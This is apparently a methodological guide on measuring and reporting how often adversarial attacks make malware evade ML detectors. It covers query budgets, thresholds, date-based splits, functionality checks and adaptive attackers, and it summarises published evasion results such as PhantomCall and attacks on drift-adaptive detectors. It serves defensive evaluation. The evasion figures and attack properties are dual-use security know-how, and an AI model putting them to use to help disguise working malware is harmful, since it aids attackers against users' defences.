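Because each count is a subset of the one before, some figures can't be calculated exactly from the counts. The number of working files that would get past both layers without a query limit is between 90 and 180, because the evaluator never sent the slower 90 to the second layer. If an evaluator publishes a record of each file's verdicts, queries and functionality result, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

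### The files and the threshold

Several choices can affect these counts, so the evaluator should make them before the test. One is how to select the malicious files. Malware that the detector barely catches will give a higher evasion rate than malware it detects with high confidence. *PhantomCall* (2026), an attack on three research classifiers for Windows malware, includes a check for this. Its best version evaded them with 85% to 100% of files, and the range was almost the same (84.5% to 100%) for files that the classifier had scored at 0.95 or more.

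Researchers should set the detection threshold to meet a target false positive rate on a separate set of benign files. The rate on new files will still differ from the target. When Nguyen and colleagues aimed for 0.1% on a very large data set, a decision-tree model flagged 0.149% of the benign test files and a neural network flagged 0.097%. They also warn that a detection rate is unlikely to be accurate if the number of test files times the desired false positive rate is below 100. By that rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 100,000 files, and 0.001% requires at least ten million.

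### What counts as a query

A cap of 100 queries is ambiguous until the evaluator says which submissions count. The total should include the first check of the unaltered file, any queries made to the target to train a substitute model, and all queries made for files that never evade detection.

Not every query to the target is equally costly. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a flagged query can get an account suspended, while an unflagged one attracts little attention. They write the attacker's cost as

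Q<sub>total</sub>c<sub>0</sub> + Q<sub>flagged</sub>c<sub>flagged</sub>,

where c<sub>0</sub> is the basic cost of any query and c<sub>flagged</sub> the extra cost of a flagged one. Suppose one attack takes 300 queries, 250 of them flagged, and another takes 900, of which 100 are flagged. The first is cheaper if the extra cost of a flagged query is less than four times the basic cost, and the second is cheaper above that. Since the two costs vary between systems, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both query counts.

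In tests on image classifiers, at least half the queries of every existing attack were flagged. Redesigning one attack reduced its flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but it then needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) proposes a method that minimises the weighted total of flagged and unflagged queries, whatever their relative weights. Even the redesigned attacks may be too conspicuous. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders.

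For malware, the two counts are often nearly equal, because an attacker who keeps altering a flagged file until it passes gets the answer "malicious" every time but the last. But an attack like *MiniMal*, which starts from a version that already passes and then removes alterations, can get many "benign" answers.

Query counts also don't show how long an attack takes. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that a local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds for each. A thousand queries therefore take about ten seconds on the local model and between 8 and 33 minutes on the cloud service. The paper also reports that many image attacks altered the picture after it had been resized, which an outsider cannot do. The equivalent mistake with malware is to pass altered features directly to the model and count each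 calculation as a query to the product.

### Whether the file still works

An evaluator who runs altered malware in a sandbox has to decide how much its behaviour may differ from the original's. Digregorio and colleagues ran the original and altered versions five times each, and some of the differences they found may have been random. An evaluator can estimate how many by comparing two sets of runs of each unaltered file as a control. If the two sets disagree for 5% of files, then a disagreement for 5% of files after alteration is no evidence that the alteration damaged them.

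An evasion rate must also account for whether the evasive files still work. Of the evasive *PhantomCall* files tested in a sandbox, 86% to 97% kept their malicious behaviour, depending on the configuration. If the configuration with the lowest figure also had the lowest evasion rate, 85%, only 73% of the originally detected malware would have become working evasive files.

Correcting an evasion rate for broken files can also go too far. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) gives three rates for one attack: 29.3% of files evaded the detector, 27.0% did so with their function preserved, and "overall success" was 24.9%. The paper also gives a pass rate of 92.4% for its validity checks. Multiplying 29.3% by 92.4% gives the second rate, and multiplying by 92.4% again gives the third, to within rounding. The same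 pattern holds for each of the four checks, so the paper appears to subtract the broken files twice in its "overall success" rate. The checks cover only the file's structure, so a file that passes them may no longer do any harm.

### Training on earlier files, testing on later ones

A detector in service meets malware written after its training. If an evaluator mixes files from all dates and divides them at random, the training set will contain close relatives of the test files. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a fair test:

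- Every training file is older than every test file.
- The malicious and benign files in each test period come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in real use.

Kan and colleagues compared random splits with splits by date on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious. DREBIN, a linear Android malware classifier, had an F<sub>1</sub> score of 0.85 with random splits, but 0.47 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from later years. A neural network with the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. When the researchers raised the share of malware in the test set to 90%, DREBIN's score on the later years rose from 0.47 to 0.53, although the detector had not improved.

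The third condition matters less for an evasion rate, which depends only on malicious files, but the first matters a lot. Malware that resembles the training data probably scores well above the threshold, so an attacker has to lower its score further. A random split is therefore likely to make a detector look harder to evade. The split also needs files from a long enough period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that no way of dividing a single snapshot can show how a detector's performance changes over time.

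### An attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can plan around it, as the attack on PAD-SMA's tamper detector showed. In *PhantomCall*, several rules for spotting the attack's changes caught every altered file, at false positive rates of 9.5% to 17.4%, but a simple change to the attack weakened the rule with the lowest false positive rate. The evaluator should therefore test attackers with and without knowledge of the defence and label the results accordingly.

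Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe detectors that can set a suspicious file aside for further analysis instead of classifying it. If the detector in the invented experiment had set aside 60 of the 360 files, the 40% evasion rate would fall to 33% under a rule that counts only the files it lets through as evasions. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick the more flattering number.

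### A test on detectors that adapt to new malware

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. It tests AdvDA, a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. Each month, the researchers retrained AdvDA on files from an earlier period, including malware from March to May 2024, and on 500 labelled files from the current month. They then tested it on the next month's malware. The test months ran from August to December.

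The researchers used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) has white-box access and changes the image directly, altering each pixel value by at most 2 or 8 on a scale of 255. These changes are made in feature space and don't produce an altered program. MalGuise alters real program files, using changes designed to preserve their function. The researchers call it a black-box attack, and it receives the detector's score.

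The researchers compared the undefended detector with eight hardened versions. Each version catches different malware, so they attacked only the files that all nine detectors caught before any alteration. The table gives the results for the smaller PGD changes. The partial defence is adversarial training in which only the newer files were altered.

| False positive rate | Files attacked over five months | Fewest in any month | Evasion, no defence | Evasion, partial defence |
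| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 623 | 54 | 100% | 40% |
| 1% | 1,345 | 188 | 100% | 27% |
| 2% | 2,152 | 317 | 100% | 18% |

The partly defended detector was more than twice as easy to evade at a false positive rate of 0.5% as at 2%. Evasion should be easier at 0.5%, because a stricter limit on false alarms means a higher threshold. But the files also differ between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of the threshold.

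The lowest rate is also based on little benign data. If Li and colleagues divided the older benign files in the same proportions as the malware, they used about 2,000 files to set each threshold, and 0.5% of those is ten false alarms. The benign files have no collection dates, so the test cannot meet the second condition for a fair time split.

PGD evaded the undefended detector with every file in every test month. MalGuise evaded it with 12.9% of files on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points between months. A test in a single month could easily have given half the average or nearly double it. The individual monthly rates appear only in charts.

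Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. The next table gives averages over all months, false positive rates, and the share of unaltered malware that each detector caught.

| Adversarial training | PGD, small changes | PGD, large changes | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small PGD changes, older and newer files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
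| MalGuise, newer files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and newer files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD. The six versions of the detector trained against PGD had MalGuise evasion rates between 10.2% and 15.0%, too close to the undefended detector's 12.9% to show a consistent benefit. Even within PGD, training on small changes left the detector vulnerable to large ones. Training on large changes cut the evasion rate for large changes from 75.9% to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

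The last row shows why the denominator matters. This detector has the lowest evasion rate against MalGuise, 3.2%, but it misses 68.7% of malware before anyone alters it. If the 3.2% applied to everything it catches, about 70% of all malware would get past it. By the same calculation, the version trained only on newer files would miss about 34% and the undefended detector about 39%. These are rough estimates, because the evasion rates were measured on malware that all nine detectors caught, which is probably harder to disguise than the rest.

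A low evasion rate can also mean that the attack tool is not working. Li and colleagues checked for this by running MalGuise on another classifier with their own malware, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They attribute MalGuise's weakness against AdvDA to the detector's neural network, which largely filters out the small, local changes that the attack makes to the image. An attack designed for that network might do better.

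### Errors and the signs that reveal them

Readers can often detect a mistake in an evasion rate from the published numbers.

| Error | Sign | Effect in the invented experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting files the detector already missed as successes | The evasion rate is above zero before any alteration, or the denominator is the whole sample although the detector missed part of it | 46% instead of 40% |
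| Counting broken files as evasions | The evaluator gives no number of altered files that ran, or tested a different set of files | 40% instead of 30% |
| Averaging over successful attacks only | The average number of queries is far below the cap although many attacks failed | 200 queries instead of 680 |
| Choosing the threshold after the test | The false positive rate on the test files matches the target exactly, and there is no separate validation set | Unknown without the validation set |
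| Describing a score-based attack as label-only | The attacker ranks rejected files by how close they came to passing, with no other source of information | The rates apply to a stronger attacker than stated |

The third row is based on a cap of 1,000 queries per file. Suppose the 360 files that passed took 200 queries each on average, and the other 540 used all 1,000. The attack then made 612,000 queries, or 680 for each file attacked and about 2,270 for each working evasive file. The average of 200 is correct for the files that passed, but an attacker does not know in advance which files those will be.

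The last error arises because "black-box" covers very different kinds of feedback. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and grouped them by whether the attacker receives only a label, the scores of the few most likely classes, or all the scores. With only two classes, the last two groups are the same, since a file that is 93% likely to be malicious is 7% likely to be benign. A malware scanner that shows its confidence in the verdict therefore gives an attacker all the scores. *PhantomCall* is a black-box attack that uses scores, so its 85% to 100% does not apply to an attacker who sees only verdicts.

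Suya and colleagues also found that some new attacks had beaten older ones only because the older ones had less information. When they gave one older attack the same resources, it overturned the published ranking. An evaluator who compares attacks should therefore give each the same access, query budget and starting knowledge.

### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for the invented experiment, with further invented details where needed.

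| Item | What to report | Invented experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Component, version and other layers tested | One static classifier, then a behavioural layer |
| Feedback | Labels, scores or nothing, for each layer | Labels from the classifier, nothing from the behavioural layer |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model and its defences | The type of features, but not the parameters or the second layer |
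| Permitted changes | Kinds of change and any limits | Any change that leaves the malware working |
| Malicious files | Source, dates and selection | 1,000 drawn at random from files first seen in July to September |
| Training data | Dates of malicious and benign files | All first seen before July |
| Operating point | Target and measured false positive rates, with file counts | Target 0.1%, set on 100,000 benign files; 0.12% on another 100,000 from July to September |
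| Query budget | Cap and what counts towards it | 1,000 per file, counting every submission to the classifier |
| Queries used | Total and flagged, including failed attacks | 612,000 in total, 611,640 flagged |
| Functionality test | Method, number of runs and result | Five sandbox runs per version; 270 of 360 files still worked |
| Other costs | Working hours and money | Not recorded |
| Counts | Files left at each stage | 1,000; 900; 360; 270; 180; 90 |
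| Main result | Rate, denominator and 95% interval | 270 of 900 detected files, or 30% (27% to 33%) |
| Gaps | What the evaluator did not test | The second layer on the 100 files missed at the start and on the 90 slower evasions |

The interval accounts only for the variation from drawing different files from the same source. It doesn't account for a better attack or for malware from a later month.

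### What the evaluator can conclude

The completed template supports some claims and rules out others.

| Subject | Claim | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | This attack produced working evasive versions of 30% of the malware that the classifier had caught | Yes, for this threshold, period and query budget |
| Classifier | No attacker could evade it with more than 30% | No, because a better search or more queries might succeed |
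| Product | At least 90 altered files got past both layers | Yes, if the product consists of these two layers as tested |
| Product | The product misses 10% of malware | No, because the 10% leaves out files that the evaluator never sent to the second layer |
| Real attackers | Attackers evade this detector 30% of the time | No, because the evaluator did not observe any attackers |

Because some files were not tested, the number that could get past both layers of the product, either altered or unaltered, ranges from 90 to 280 of the 1,000 original files (9% to 28%). Even the upper figure assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the behavioural layer. One who did could alter the files to evade both layers.

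An evasion rate measured on one product is also a poor guide to the rate on another. Košťál and Jureček altered files to evade a research classifier, then scanned them with the commercial products on VirusTotal. Most of the ten products that they consider the best resisted these files well, but certain others were highly vulnerable. An average over the products would have hidden this difference, so an evaluator should report the rate for each product separately.

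The 30% evasion rate is the result for one simulated attacker. Claims about real attackers need different evidence, such as altered malware recovered from incidents, the number of attempts behind each success and how much the attackers spent. The evaluator could use that evidence to check whether the 100-query limit, the permitted changes and the choice of files resemble what real attackers do.
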